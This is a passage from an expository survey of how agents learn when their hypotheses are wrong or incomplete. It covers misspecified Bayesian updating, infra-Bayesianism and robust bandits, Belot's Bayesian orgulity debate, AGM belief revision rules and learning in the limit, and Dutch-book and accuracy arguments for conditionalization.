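The two hypotheses are not equally wrong. The KL divergence from the true 50% is about 0.087 for a bias of 0.3 and about 0.223 for a bias of 0.8. On average, each toss therefore adds 0.136 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.3. One can also see this by taking a head and a tail together. Their joint probability is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under one hypothesis and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the other, so each such pair multiplies the odds by 1.3125. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are about 800,000 to 1. (Luck still matters at this stage. With 57 or more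 heads, which happens about one time in ten, the agent would favour 0.8 instead. After several thousand tosses, luck hardly matters.)

The agent is now practically certain that heads has a 30% chance, and it will keep forecasting 30% although half the tosses land heads. It would sell for 40 cents a ticket that pays $1 on heads, losing 10 cents per ticket on average, and seeing more tosses would not correct this. Learning has made its forecasts worse, since the first one, 0.55, had an expected excess log loss of only 0.005, and the expected excess is now 17 times as large. The average of two bad hypotheses happened to be better than either of them, and Bayes' rule replaced it with the less bad one. The bound still holds, because the agent's total log loss exceeds that of the 0.3 hypothesis by no more than ln 2.

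Throughout this process the agent's credences are probabilistically coherent and have the martingale property. Before the first toss, its weight on 0.3 is 0.5. Heads would lower this to 0.27 and tails would raise it to 0.78. The agent thinks heads has a 55% chance, so it expects its weight after the toss to average 0.5, the same as now. But the coin lands heads half the time, so the true average is 0.525. Someone who knew that the coin was fair could predict which way the agent's beliefs would drift, but the agent could not.

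In 1966, Robert Berk proved the general result that, under fairly mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. These hypotheses can be good enough for prediction. If the agent had also considered a bias of 0.49, it would have settled on that and predicted almost as well as if it had known the true bias. But a hypothesis that predicts observations well can still be wrong in other ways. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, the agent's estimates of averages and hidden variables may be badly wrong, and it may misidentify what causes what.

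If two hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent considers only 0.3 and 0.7 as the probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. A lead of six raises the agent's credence in 0.7 above 0.99. With a fair coin, the lead drifts far in both directions and returns to zero infinitely often. At the ten-thousandth toss, there is about a 96% chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one of the two biases, although both are equally far from the truth, and it will keep switching between them forever.

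One repair is to learn more slowly. A tempered posterior raises each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior:

new weight ∝ prior weight × likelihood^η

With η = 0.1, the 100 typical tosses of the first example give odds of about 4 to 1 instead of 800,000 to 1, and the agent forecasts heads at 0.40 instead of 0.30. But a fixed η only delays the problem, because after 1,000 tosses the odds are again about 800,000 to 1. The statistician Peter Grünwald's version uses the η that would have done best on earlier observations. He and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that ordinary Bayesian regression can favour needlessly complicated curves when the model is wrong about the noise, and that tempering fixed this in their simulations. Tempering helps when Bayes' rule fails to settle on a good hypothesis, but only if that hypothesis is among those the agent already considers.

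### Agents inside their environment

The natural remedy is to consider more hypotheses, and for a coin this works well. Demski and Garrabrant argue that it cannot work for an agent that is part of its environment. A complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, and therefore of the model itself, which would leave no room for anything else. Mathematically, AIXI avoids this only because it stands outside its environment and has more computing power than anything in it. A robot in an office is made of the same materials as the office and is much smaller than the world around it. (If it somehow had the exact laws of physics, it still couldn't work out most of their consequences. This is the separate problem of logical uncertainty.)

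Besides being large, the environment may react to what the agent believes. Demski and Garrabrant describe a mapmaker who wants to draw the final route of an unfinished road. The construction crew plans to look at her map and build the road somewhere else, so any route she draws will be wrong. She can avoid this only by giving probabilities instead of a single route, much as a rock-paper-scissors player avoids being predictable by choosing at random.

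Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain how the grain of truth problem arises when two learners interact. Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some set H. To do well, Alice needs a strategy that learns to play well against everything in H, but that strategy may not itself be in H. If it isn't and she uses it, Bob's assumption about her is false. The problem is to find a natural, general set that contains strategies that learn to play well against everything in it.

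Theorists have made some progress with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. When a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. Demski and Garrabrant consider this a very general solution, though it requires agents with unlimited computing power. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the problem open.

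### Hypotheses that leave something out

If no hypothesis that fits inside the agent can describe the whole environment, the agent could use hypotheses that describe only part of it. This is the idea behind infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed in a series of posts that began in 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.8, and can change from toss to toss, is true of a fair coin.

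The agent evaluates each action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, without assigning credences to the distributions within it, and chooses the action with the highest such value. In the example of the $1 ticket on heads, it would refuse to sell for 40 cents, because the ticket could be worth 80 cents. It would also refuse to buy at 40 cents, even though buying would have earned it an average of 10 cents each time. It therefore avoids the Bayesian agent's losses but misses some gains.

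People often seem to reason this way. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people would pay less for a bet on the second urn than for one on the first, whichever colour they bet on. No single prior explains this, because if each bet pays $100, the expected values of betting on red and on black from the same urn must add up to $100, so the bets on the second urn can't both be worth less than $50. With a set of distributions in which the chance of red runs from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet is worth $40 in the worst case.

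Guarding against the worst case makes updating harder. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins $1 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent learns this and can bet on red or black, again for $1. Before the draw, planning to bet on black guarantees a two-thirds chance of winning, because 60 balls are black or yellow. Planning to bet on red guarantees only one third, because there may be no yellow balls. But if the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and conditionalizes each distribution in its set, the chance of red is at least one third while the chance of black might be zero, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red.

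The infra-Bayesian update prevents such reversals. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent attaches a constant to each distribution, equal to the reward it would have expected from the possibilities the observation ruled out. In the urn example, if all 60 unknown balls are yellow, a bet on black can no longer win, but the plan had already given the agent a two-thirds chance of winning with yellow. Once the agent counts that chance, black still guarantees two thirds and red one third, so it keeps to its plan. When the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

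### Learning from incomplete hypotheses

An agent also has to learn which incomplete hypothesis is true. Kosoy's thesis gives the example of an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights each day. It may be reasonable to assume that residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, even though their choice between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the traffic lights. The algorithm can learn that average from experience and guard against the worst possible split between beach and cinema trips without predicting the split.

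In these problems, called robust bandits, the agent chooses an action on each of T rounds. The true hypothesis gives a set of outcome distributions for that action, and an adversary picks any distribution from the set, perhaps a different one each time. Let V be the highest average reward that any action guarantees under the true hypothesis. The agent's regret is

T × V − (its expected total reward)

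Kosoy proved that for a large class of these problems, an agent can keep its regret over T rounds roughly proportional to √T. Its average regret per round then shrinks like 1/√T, so over enough rounds the agent does about as well on average as if it had known the true hypothesis from the start.

V is a modest standard, which Kosoy acknowledges is a drawback of the approach. An agent that knew what the adversary would do might earn far more than V. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes a partial compensation. Several incomplete hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the agent's hypotheses include a more precise one that is also true, the agent will benefit from the extra precision even though it prepared for worse.

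Their results cover a wide range of problems but don't address computation time, which Kosoy and Pathak study. In their main case, actions and outcomes are points in two balls, and the hypothesis consists of linear equations that link each action to the average outcomes the adversary can produce. At first the learner assumes that the adversary has few options, which makes actions look better than they are. It picks the action with the best apparent guarantee and repeats it. If the average result falls outside what it thought possible, it enlarges its estimate of the adversary's options. The number of these surprises grows only with the logarithm of T, and when there is no surprise, the reward is close to what the learner expected. The learner may never discover options that the adversary never uses, but it doesn't need to know about them.

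The learner runs in polynomial time and has regret of about √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. (Kosoy and Pathak had proved a weaker bound of about T^(2/3), which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then improved.) But small changes make the problem NP-hard, which almost certainly rules out any efficient method. One such change is to have the outcomes form a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart instead of a ball. In such cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

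Incomplete hypotheses can also help with pure prediction. In Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), a learner may name several labels for each case. Its prediction counts as correct if the right label is among them and the true hypothesis allows all of them, so naming every label doesn't guarantee success. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best upper limit the learner can guarantee on its mistakes over N cases is constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, depending on the set of hypotheses. If the limit is proportional to N, the learner may never learn to predict well.

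In tests of the first working infra-Bayesian agent, the gain depended heavily on the environment. Aryal and colleagues gave their agents two arms, one paying $1 on 70% of pulls and the other on 30%, without telling them which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing $1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability and prepared for the worst.

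When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that assigned them a prior probability of 1% had a median regret of about 610, while the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior each had 9.6. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so the cautious infra-Bayesian agent's regret was equivalent to 99 such pulls.

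This is a fair demonstration of caution, but it doesn't test what happens when realizability fails, because both kinds of world were among the Bayesian agent's hypotheses. That agent did badly because its prior was wrong by a factor of 99. In another experiment by the same team, one arm's chance of giving a reward could vary from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other's from 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm and would have kept doing so however often the first gave more reward. That is sensible if an adversary might be setting a trap, but wasteful otherwise.

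Infra-Bayesianism also weakens the realizability assumption, but it still requires at least one of the agent's incomplete hypotheses to be true. An agent that is sure the chance of heads lies between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, will be wrong about a fair coin. A hypothesis broad enough to be safely true may guarantee so little that it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

### Must a Bayesian be certain of success?

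Before the first toss, the agent that considered only 0.3 and 0.8 was certain that it would discover the coin's true bias. It thought that one of the two was correct and that enough tosses would show which. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that Bayesian agents in general have to be this confident, including those that rule nothing out, and that this counts against Bayesianism. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

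His target is a theorem that many Bayesians cite in their own defence. Suppose an agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and conditionalizes on each. For any hypothesis that the full sequence would settle, the agent's prior assigns probability 1 to its credence converging to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. The theorem covers nearly any hypothesis definable in terms of the sequence. But the probability is the agent's own, so the theorem gives nobody else a reason to expect the agent to succeed.

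An agent's confidence that it will find the truth is sometimes justified. For example, it will almost surely learn the unknown bias of a coin if its prior gives some probability to every range of biases, however narrow. Belot contrasts this with processes that have infinitely many possible outcomes, where typical priors fail to converge to the truth for typical hypotheses, even though the agent is just as sure that it will succeed.

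Belot's main example asks whether the sequence is the binary expansion of a rational number, which is true if it eventually repeats. Call an agent open-minded if, whatever data it has seen, some further data would raise its credence that the number is rational above 50% and other data would lower it below 50%. Suppose two players take turns adding as many digits as they like. On each turn, the second player can add digits that push the agent's credence above 50% and then digits that push it below. Whatever the first player does, the credence keeps crossing 50% and never converges. Mathematicians call a set comeager if the second player can always force the sequence into it, and Belot calls the members of such a set typical. So the agent typically fails to learn the answer, but it has to give this failure probability 0. Belot thinks a reasonable agent should be allowed some doubt about whether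 it will learn the answer.

How common such cases are depends on the kind of question. *Pride and Probability* (2024) identifies several classes of problems for which convergence to the truth is typical in Belot's sense, but shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not typical.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that this notion of typicality is a poor guide to what to believe. In the same two-player game, the second player can add heads until more than 99% of the tosses so far are heads, then add tails until fewer than 1% are, and so on with ever more extreme targets. So in a typical sequence the frequency of heads swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. An agent that gave all typical sets probability 1 would be certain of such swings, and no run of ordinary coin tosses would change its mind. Cisewski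 and colleagues prefer to measure modesty by how far shared evidence can bring agents with different opinions into agreement. They rely on David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem that two Bayesians who agree about which events have probability 0 will expect their credences to merge as they see the same data.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think this reply attacks a stronger claim than Belot needs. He needs to say only that agents may give typical failures a positive probability, not that they must. They still doubt that topology has much to do with how confident one should be, and ask for an explanation of why it would. But they also defend Elga's answer from *Bayesian humility* (2015), which accepts Belot's premise.

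Elga's answer is to give up countable additivity, the rule that extends the ordinary addition of probabilities to infinite lists of exclusive possibilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti objected that under this rule an agent can't regard a lottery with one ticket for every whole number as fair, because equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity and zeros would add up to zero, instead of one. The convergence theorem depends on countable additivity, so Bayesians who reject the rule are free to doubt that they will succeed.

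Elga's example involves a coin that changes its bias once, either from 90% heads to 10% or the other way round. As in de Finetti's lottery, each particular toss has probability 0 of being the one at which the change happens, so however many tosses the agent has seen, it is sure that the change is still to come. If it sees mostly heads, it becomes confident that heads will be rare in the long run. After the change, it sees mostly tails and wrongly becomes confident that heads will be common. Elga concludes that the agent can foresee its own failure. Cisewski and colleagues dispute this, because at every toss the agent is certain that the change is still to come and so that its present opinion is right.

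Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020) take the objection further in *Deceptive Credences*. An agent like this can become ever more certain of a falsehood, and it can't tell this apart from becoming certain of the truth. It will make the same decisions as an agent that is sure of success, so they see little point in calling it modest.

A theorem of Nielsen and Stewart generalises this worry, although they offer the theorem in Elga's defence. They prove that for any ordinary set of credences about finite runs of data, there is a modest agent that has the same credences about those runs but assigns probability 1 to every typical failure. This agent and the ordinary one would make the same forecast for every observable toss, so their Brier scores would always be equal.

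## Revising a ranking of possibilities

The agents so far have all used probabilities, but an agent can also hold and change beliefs using only a ranking of possibilities. Someone who hears a crash in the kitchen may find the cat a more plausible cause than a burglar, and a burglar more plausible than an earthquake, without any idea how much more. A plausibility order ranks possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. The agent believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked worlds.

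Most work on how such beliefs should change starts from a theory that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, called AGM after their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that AGM's central idea is minimal change. An agent that learns something new adds it to its beliefs and gives up only as many old ones as it must to avoid a contradiction.

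Logic often leaves open which beliefs to give up. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. They then learn that the party won't support it. Abe's belief about Smith didn't depend on the party's position, so he keeps it. Bob expected her to vote for the subsidy only because he thought she would vote with her party, so he now expects her to vote against it. A ranking captures this difference. Both men initially ranked the same world first, but they differed on which world came first among those where the party opposes the subsidy.

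In 1988 Adam Grove proved that AGM revision, in its full form, always amounts to consulting a ranking of possible worlds by plausibility. When the agent learns p, it comes to believe whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where p holds. This rule determines what the agent believes after one piece of evidence but not how it should rank the worlds afterwards, and without a new ranking the agent can't respond to the next piece.

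### Three rules for a new ranking

Suppose a naturalist wants to know which animals live in a wood. It may have only owls, only foxes, or both. She listens at night. A hoot fits "only owls" and "both", and a bark fits "only foxes" and "both". A quiet night tells her nothing, since the animals may simply be silent. (This is a concrete version of an abstract example from Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*.)

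An agent that ranks possible worlds by plausibility can revise its ranking by conditioning, which deletes every world where the observation is false and keeps the others in their old order. This is the counterpart for rankings of conditionalization for probabilities. Lexicographic revision keeps every world but moves those that fit the observation ahead of those that don't, preserving the old order within each group. Minimal revision moves only the most plausible worlds that fit the observation to the front and leaves the rest in their old order.

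The table shows what happens if the wood has both animals and she initially ranks "only foxes" first, "only owls" second and "both" last. Each cell lists the worlds from most to least plausible, with "owls" and "foxes" short for "only owls" and "only foxes".

| Rule | At first | After a hoot | After a bark | After another hoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | foxes, owls, both | owls, both | both | both |
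| Lexicographic revision | foxes, owls, both | owls, both, foxes | both, foxes, owls | both, owls, foxes |
| Minimal revision | foxes, owls, both | owls, foxes, both | foxes, owls, both | owls, foxes, both |

With conditioning or lexicographic revision, she has the right answer once she has heard both animals. With minimal revision, the bark returns her to her original ranking. "Both" never moves up, because each sound has a more plausible explanation. If hoots and barks keep alternating, she switches between "only owls" and "only foxes" forever. If she hears only barks from some night on, she settles on "only foxes", even though she once heard an owl. Kelly named this kind of failure "inductive amnesia" in *Iterated Belief Revision, Reliability, and Inductive Amnesia* (1999) and traced it to strict versions of minimal change.

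Minimal revision is still appealing because it extends AGM's principle of minimal change from beliefs to rankings. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed that evidence for p should shift the worlds where p is true relative to those where it is false, without changing the order within either group. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) points out that, among the rules that obey this, minimal revision changes the ranking least and lexicographic revision changes it most. The paper introduces a rule in between, restrained revision, which works like minimal revision but also uses the evidence to break ties further down the ranking. This wouldn't help the naturalist, because the naturalist's ranking has no ties.

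### Learning the truth in the limit

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry contrasts belief revision theory, which focuses on consistency, with learning theory, which studies whether an agent arrives at the truth. Baltag and colleagues examine whether the three rules lead an agent to the truth. Their agent receives an endless stream of true observations, in which every true observation that could be made eventually appears.

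The agent identifies the actual world in the limit if, on any such stream, it reaches a point after which it always names only that world. It doesn't have to know that it has reached this point. In a wood with only owls, the naturalist can believe "only owls" from the first hoot and always be right, but she can never rule out hearing a bark tomorrow. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold introduced identification in the limit in 1967 to study how one might learn a grammar from examples.

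A problem is learnable if some method identifies every one of its worlds in the limit. Some problems are not learnable. Suppose a machine prints whole numbers, and either it never prints a number above some maximum or it eventually prints every whole number. If a learner settles on "every number", it does so after seeing a finite run of numbers. A machine whose maximum is the largest number in that run could have printed the same run and could go on repeating those numbers forever, so the learner would never discover its mistake.

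Baltag and colleagues proved that conditioning and lexicographic revision can learn every learnable problem, but minimal revision can't. Whether the first two methods succeed depends on the starting order. Conditioning works for the naturalist only if she initially ranks "both" below the other two worlds. If she ranks it above "only owls" and the wood has only owls, nothing she hears will rule out "both".

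Their proof shows how to find a suitable order using what learning theorists call tell-tales. In a learnable problem, every world has a finite set of observations after which it is safe to guess that world, because a later observation will contradict the guess if it is wrong. One hoot is enough to guess "only owls", since a bark would refute it, while "both" requires a hoot and a bark. Baltag and colleagues show that one can always choose tell-tales so that each world ranks ahead of every other world that fits its tell-tale. Once the true world's tell-tale has appeared, conditioning has deleted every world that doesn't fit it, and the true world ranks first among the rest. Lexicographic revision leads to the same belief, because any world that contradicts a true observation falls behind the true world and stays there.

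No starting order lets minimal revision lead the naturalist to the truth in every case. If she starts by ranking "both" below the other two possibilities, she never comes to believe it, even in a wood that has both. If she starts by ranking it above "only owls" or level with it, she never settles on "only owls" in a wood that has only owls, and the same is true for foxes.

Some problems need a very unusual starting order. Suppose an agent is looking for a hidden whole number and hears only upper bounds, such as "at most 40" and "at most 17", with every true bound turning up eventually. It should always guess the lowest bound so far. To do this by conditioning, it has to rank each number behind the next larger one, so before any evidence arrives it has no most plausible world. An ordinary ranking puts some number first, say 12. If the hidden number is 17, every true bound also fits 12, so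 the agent never has a reason to change its guess. Baltag and colleagues prove that no rule can learn this problem from an ordinary ranking if it keeps the agent's belief whenever the evidence already agrees with that belief. All AGM rules keep the belief in that case, so even the two that can learn every learnable problem sometimes need a starting order that most of the belief revision literature excludes.

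### Where minimal revision succeeds

The naturalist has trouble with minimal revision because she can't observe that an animal is absent. If a reliable ranger could also tell her "no foxes" or "no owls", each of the three worlds would have a combination of reports that fits it alone. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, prove that minimal revision can learn every problem in which each world has a finite set of observations that fits it alone.

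The agent should start with all worlds tied. The true world fits every observation, so it is always in the group that moves to the front. Every other world contradicts some observation sooner or later, falls behind the true one and can never catch up. It follows that minimal revision can learn any problem with finitely many worlds in which the agent can observe the opposite of anything it can observe. With infinitely many worlds this guarantee fails. (Baltag and colleagues give a four-world example that is meant to show a failure with finitely many, but it leaves out the opposites of two of its three observations.)

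These problems are fairly easy, since an agent could wait until the observations fit only one world and then make a single guess. An agent that uses minimal revision can also learn some problems where waiting for certainty wouldn't work. If the naturalist knows that the wood has foxes but not whether it has owls, she can start by ranking "only foxes" first and "both" second. The first hoot permanently moves "both" to first place. If no hoot ever comes, she is right from the start, but she never becomes certain.

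Baccini and colleagues also work out which starting orders let minimal revision succeed when there are finitely many worlds. Every world needs an observation that favours it. An observation favours a world if the world fits it and no other world that fits it is more plausible. If another world that fits the observation is equally plausible, a different observation that favours the first world must rule the other out. When "only owls" and "only foxes" both start ahead of "both", neither a hoot nor a bark favours "both", so the agent can't learn it. Nobody has yet characterized all the problems that minimal revision can learn.

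### When some observations are false

Conditioning on a false observation permanently deletes the actual world, because the rule cannot restore deleted worlds. (A credence of 0 causes the same problem for a Bayesian.) Baltag and colleagues therefore ask what happens if the stream contains a finite number of false observations and the agent eventually observes the opposite of each.

Suppose the naturalist now relies on visitors' reports that an animal is present or absent. She adds the possibility that the wood has neither animal, and starts with all four worlds tied. The wood actually has owls but no foxes. The first visitor wrongly reports foxes, and the second wrongly reports no owls. The third correctly reports owls, and every visitor after that correctly reports no foxes.

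With conditioning, the first report deletes the true world and the third deletes the last one left. With lexicographic revision, she ends up correctly believing "only owls". With minimal revision, she ends up sure that there are no foxes but undecided about owls, and stays that way however many more visitors tell her there are no foxes. When the third visitor reports owls, she still believes there are foxes, so she moves only "both", the most plausible world with owls, to the front. The later reports then displace "both", and the owl report no longer affects what she believes.

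Baccini and colleagues use this sequence to show that minimal revision loses its guarantee for finite problems once errors can occur, even if later observations correct them all. Lexicographic revision keeps its guarantee. Baltag and colleagues prove that if an agent revises by p and later by "not p", its ranking ends up the same as if it had never received the first report, so corrected errors don't affect the final ranking.

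But this works only because the errors stop. In the tiger problem, each growl comes from the wrong door 15% of the time. An agent using lexicographic revision always believes the latest growl, because its ranking records which door is more plausible but not how much evidence supports that ordering. It is therefore right 85% of the time however long it listens, while an agent that conditionalizes becomes almost certain which door hides the tiger.

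For the same reason, opposing evidence can't cancel out. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, compares revision rules by the rankings they can produce. An agent that starts completely indifferent and uses minimal or lexicographic revision can reach any ranking, given the right sequence of evidence. Once it has ranked one world above another, further evidence can reverse their order but can't make them tie again. After one growl from each side, the Bayesian agent is back at 50%, while the agent with a ranking believes the more recent one.

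Some rules can restore ties, but Liberatore shows that no rule can restore complete indifference if it has two natural properties: the agent believes the new evidence, and learning a logical truth changes nothing. An agent that learns its main source was a fraud might well want to return to having no opinion, but it would need a separate operation for withdrawing beliefs, which AGM theorists call contraction.

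### Simulated agents with and without biases

The theorems show whether a rule can fail, but not how often it does. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (Papadamos and Gierasimczuk, 2023) tested the three rules on random problems with about five worlds and twelve possible observations. Each test used a randomly chosen true world and starting order, and gave the agents a list of all the true observations. In series of 200 tests, conditioning found the true world 94–98% of the time, lexicographic revision 97–99% and minimal revision 77–82%.

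Conditioning and lexicographic revision failed in some tests, although both can learn every learnable problem. Unsuitable starting orders probably account for more of these failures than unlearnable random problems, which is the explanation Papadamos and Gierasimczuk give. A problem this small is unlearnable only if two of its worlds fit exactly the same observations, which should be rare with a dozen random observations. The two rules always agree on the most plausible worlds when the observations are true, so the gap between their results does not reflect a difference in learning power. Minimal revision did fairly well, although it is not guaranteed to learn every learnable problem. All the rules did worse with more worlds, so these figures are a poor guide to larger problems.

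Papadamos and Gierasimczuk then built biased versions of each rule. To model framing bias, they let the agent read an observation as more specific than it was, as when the naturalist hears a rustle and takes it for a fox. Conditioning deletes the true world if that world doesn't fit the narrower reading. Lexicographic revision can recover, provided the misreadings stop and all the true observations then arrive.

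An agent with anchoring bias considers only the most plausible worlds that fit the latest observation, and picks one at random if several tie. With unlimited resources, this bias generally made agents less successful, except under minimal revision. When agents in another experiment could revise at most about seven times, the anchored agents beat the unbiased ones. This isn't surprising, because the test counted a tie as a failure, and a random choice between two tied worlds is right half the time. Breaking ties at random would worsen an agent's Brier score. On a coin toss, replacing a credence of 0.5 with certainty raises the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.5.

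Confirmation bias bears most directly on when an agent should protect its existing beliefs. AGM agents always accept new information, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes alternatives that let an agent refuse it. In David Makinson's screened revision, for example, the agent rejects anything that contradicts a protected core of beliefs. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk use a milder form of resistance. Their "stubbornness function" gives each proposition a whole number, which is how many times the agent must receive the contrary observation before it revises against that proposition. A value of 1 means no bias. If the naturalist's number for "there are no foxes" is 3, she ignores two barks and revises at the third. In one of their examples, an email system keeps treating someone as the account's owner until the third wrong password.

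Conditioning and lexicographic revision lose their guarantee when the agent is stubborn. If every value is 2 and the agent observes each true fact exactly once, it never revises, so it keeps its starting belief whichever world is actual. A stream that repeats every true fact infinitely often restores the guarantee, because each count eventually reaches its threshold and the agent then receives again everything it had ignored. In the simulations, which set the values at random from 1 to 5, stubborn agents did worse than unbiased ones. Their lists had only about 15 observations, so an agent that needed to hear something five times would often not have heard it enough.

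These simulations could show only the drawbacks of stubbornness, because every observation in them was true. It makes sense for the email system to wait, since honest users mistype their passwords. But in Papadamos and Gierasimczuk's model the counts never go back to zero, so stubbornness delays errors without preventing them. If one report in twenty wrongly mentions foxes, a naturalist with a threshold of 3 will hear three such reports in about sixty, and every false report after that will change her mind at once.

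## Bayes' rule and rival ways to update probabilities

Credences can record how much evidence an agent has, which a ranking can't do. But the laws of probability constrain credences only at a single time. They allow an agent to have credence 0.5 in rain at noon and 0.9 a minute later, without any new evidence. Conditionalization links earlier credences to later ones, so it needs separate arguments. The two main arguments concern bets and accuracy.

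### Betting against a known rule

Suppose an urn holds three balls. An agent gives credence 0.5 to "two are violet and one is green" and 0.5 to "one is violet and two are green". Someone will draw a ball at random. If it is violet, conditionalizing would raise the agent's credence that the urn is mostly violet to 2/3. Suppose the agent instead follows a rule that would raise it to 0.72.

A bookmaker who knows this can take the agent's money. Before the draw he buys from it a ticket that pays $100 if the urn is mostly violet, on the understanding that the sale is off if the ball is green. By the agent's own credences, $66.67 is a fair price. He also offers an even-money bet of $2.67 that the ball will be violet, which the agent considers fair too. If the ball is violet, the agent wins the $2.67 but now values the ticket at $72, so it buys the ticket back and loses $5.33 on the two trades.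 If the ball is green, the sale is off and the agent loses its $2.67. Either way it ends up about $2.67 poorer. (If the agent's rule moved it too little instead of too much, he would sell it the ticket first and buy it back more cheaply after a violet ball. The agent would still bet on violet in the side bet.)

A set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent but together certain to lose money, is called a Dutch book. In *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, Pettigrew (2021) traces the general argument to a seminar by David Lewis in the 1970s. Lewis proved that an agent is vulnerable to a Dutch book whenever its updating rule differs from conditionalization.

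The argument assumes that the agent accepts any bet that looks fair at the time, that it will learn the colour of the ball with certainty, and that the bookmaker knows the agent's updating rule before the draw. Without knowing the rule, the bookmaker can't tell whether to start by buying or selling the ticket. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, points out that an agent may avoid the trap by looking ahead before betting. He also compares the loss to a restaurant bill, which is foreseeable and avoidable but may be worth paying for what one gets in return. Pettigrew agrees that the threat of a sure loss isn't decisive, since few agents will ever face such an odd series of bets.

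### Accuracy by the agent's own lights

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, argue from accuracy instead. Before the draw, the agent chooses a plan for which credences to adopt if the ball is violet and which to adopt if it is green. Greaves and Wallace prove that the plan to conditionalize has the best expected accuracy score, calculated with the agent's prior.

The proof considers each possible observation separately. In the cases where the ball is violet, the agent's prior gives twice as much weight to a mostly violet urn as to a mostly green one. The best credence in a mostly violet urn under a strictly proper score is therefore 2/3. On the Brier score, a credence of 2/3 has an expected penalty of 0.222, compared with 0.225 for a credence of 0.72. The same reasoning applies to a green ball, and a plan that is best for each observation is best overall.

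The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* makes explicit that the argument requires a proper penalty. If the penalty were the absolute difference, the agent would do best to jump to certainty. The argument also assumes that the evidence is one of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities and that the agent is certain which one it received. The expected penalty is calculated from the agent's own prior, so the plan with the lowest expected penalty can still do worse in a particular case. If the urn really is mostly violet and the ball is violet, 0.72 is closer to the truth than 2/3. An agent whose prior is badly wrong can also badly misjudge which plan will serve it best, as with the fair coin and the two biased hypotheses.

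Douven objects that the result concerns only the next update, and that the agent judges that update using beliefs it is about to give up. Pettigrew answers the first point by extending the theorem to any series of updates, however the agent weights early accuracy against late accuracy. He answers the second with a theorem that doesn't use expectations. If an agent's rule isn't Bayesian for its prior, some other prior combined with conditionalization has a better total score in every possible world, and nothing beats a prior combined with conditionalization in every world. This is a stronger reason to avoid other rules, although the better combination may start from a prior that the agent finds strange.

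### Evidence without certainty

Both arguments suppose that the agent becomes certain of something. Suppose instead that the light is poor and the agent, after a glimpse of the ball, is 80% sure that it is violet. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed averaging the two credences it would have had if it were certain, weighted by how sure it is of each colour:

P*(H) = P*(violet) × P(H | violet) + P*(green) × P(H | green)

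P is the credence before the glimpse and P* is the credence after it. The credence that the urn is mostly violet becomes 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.60. If the agent were certain of the colour, the rule would reduce to ordinary conditionalization.

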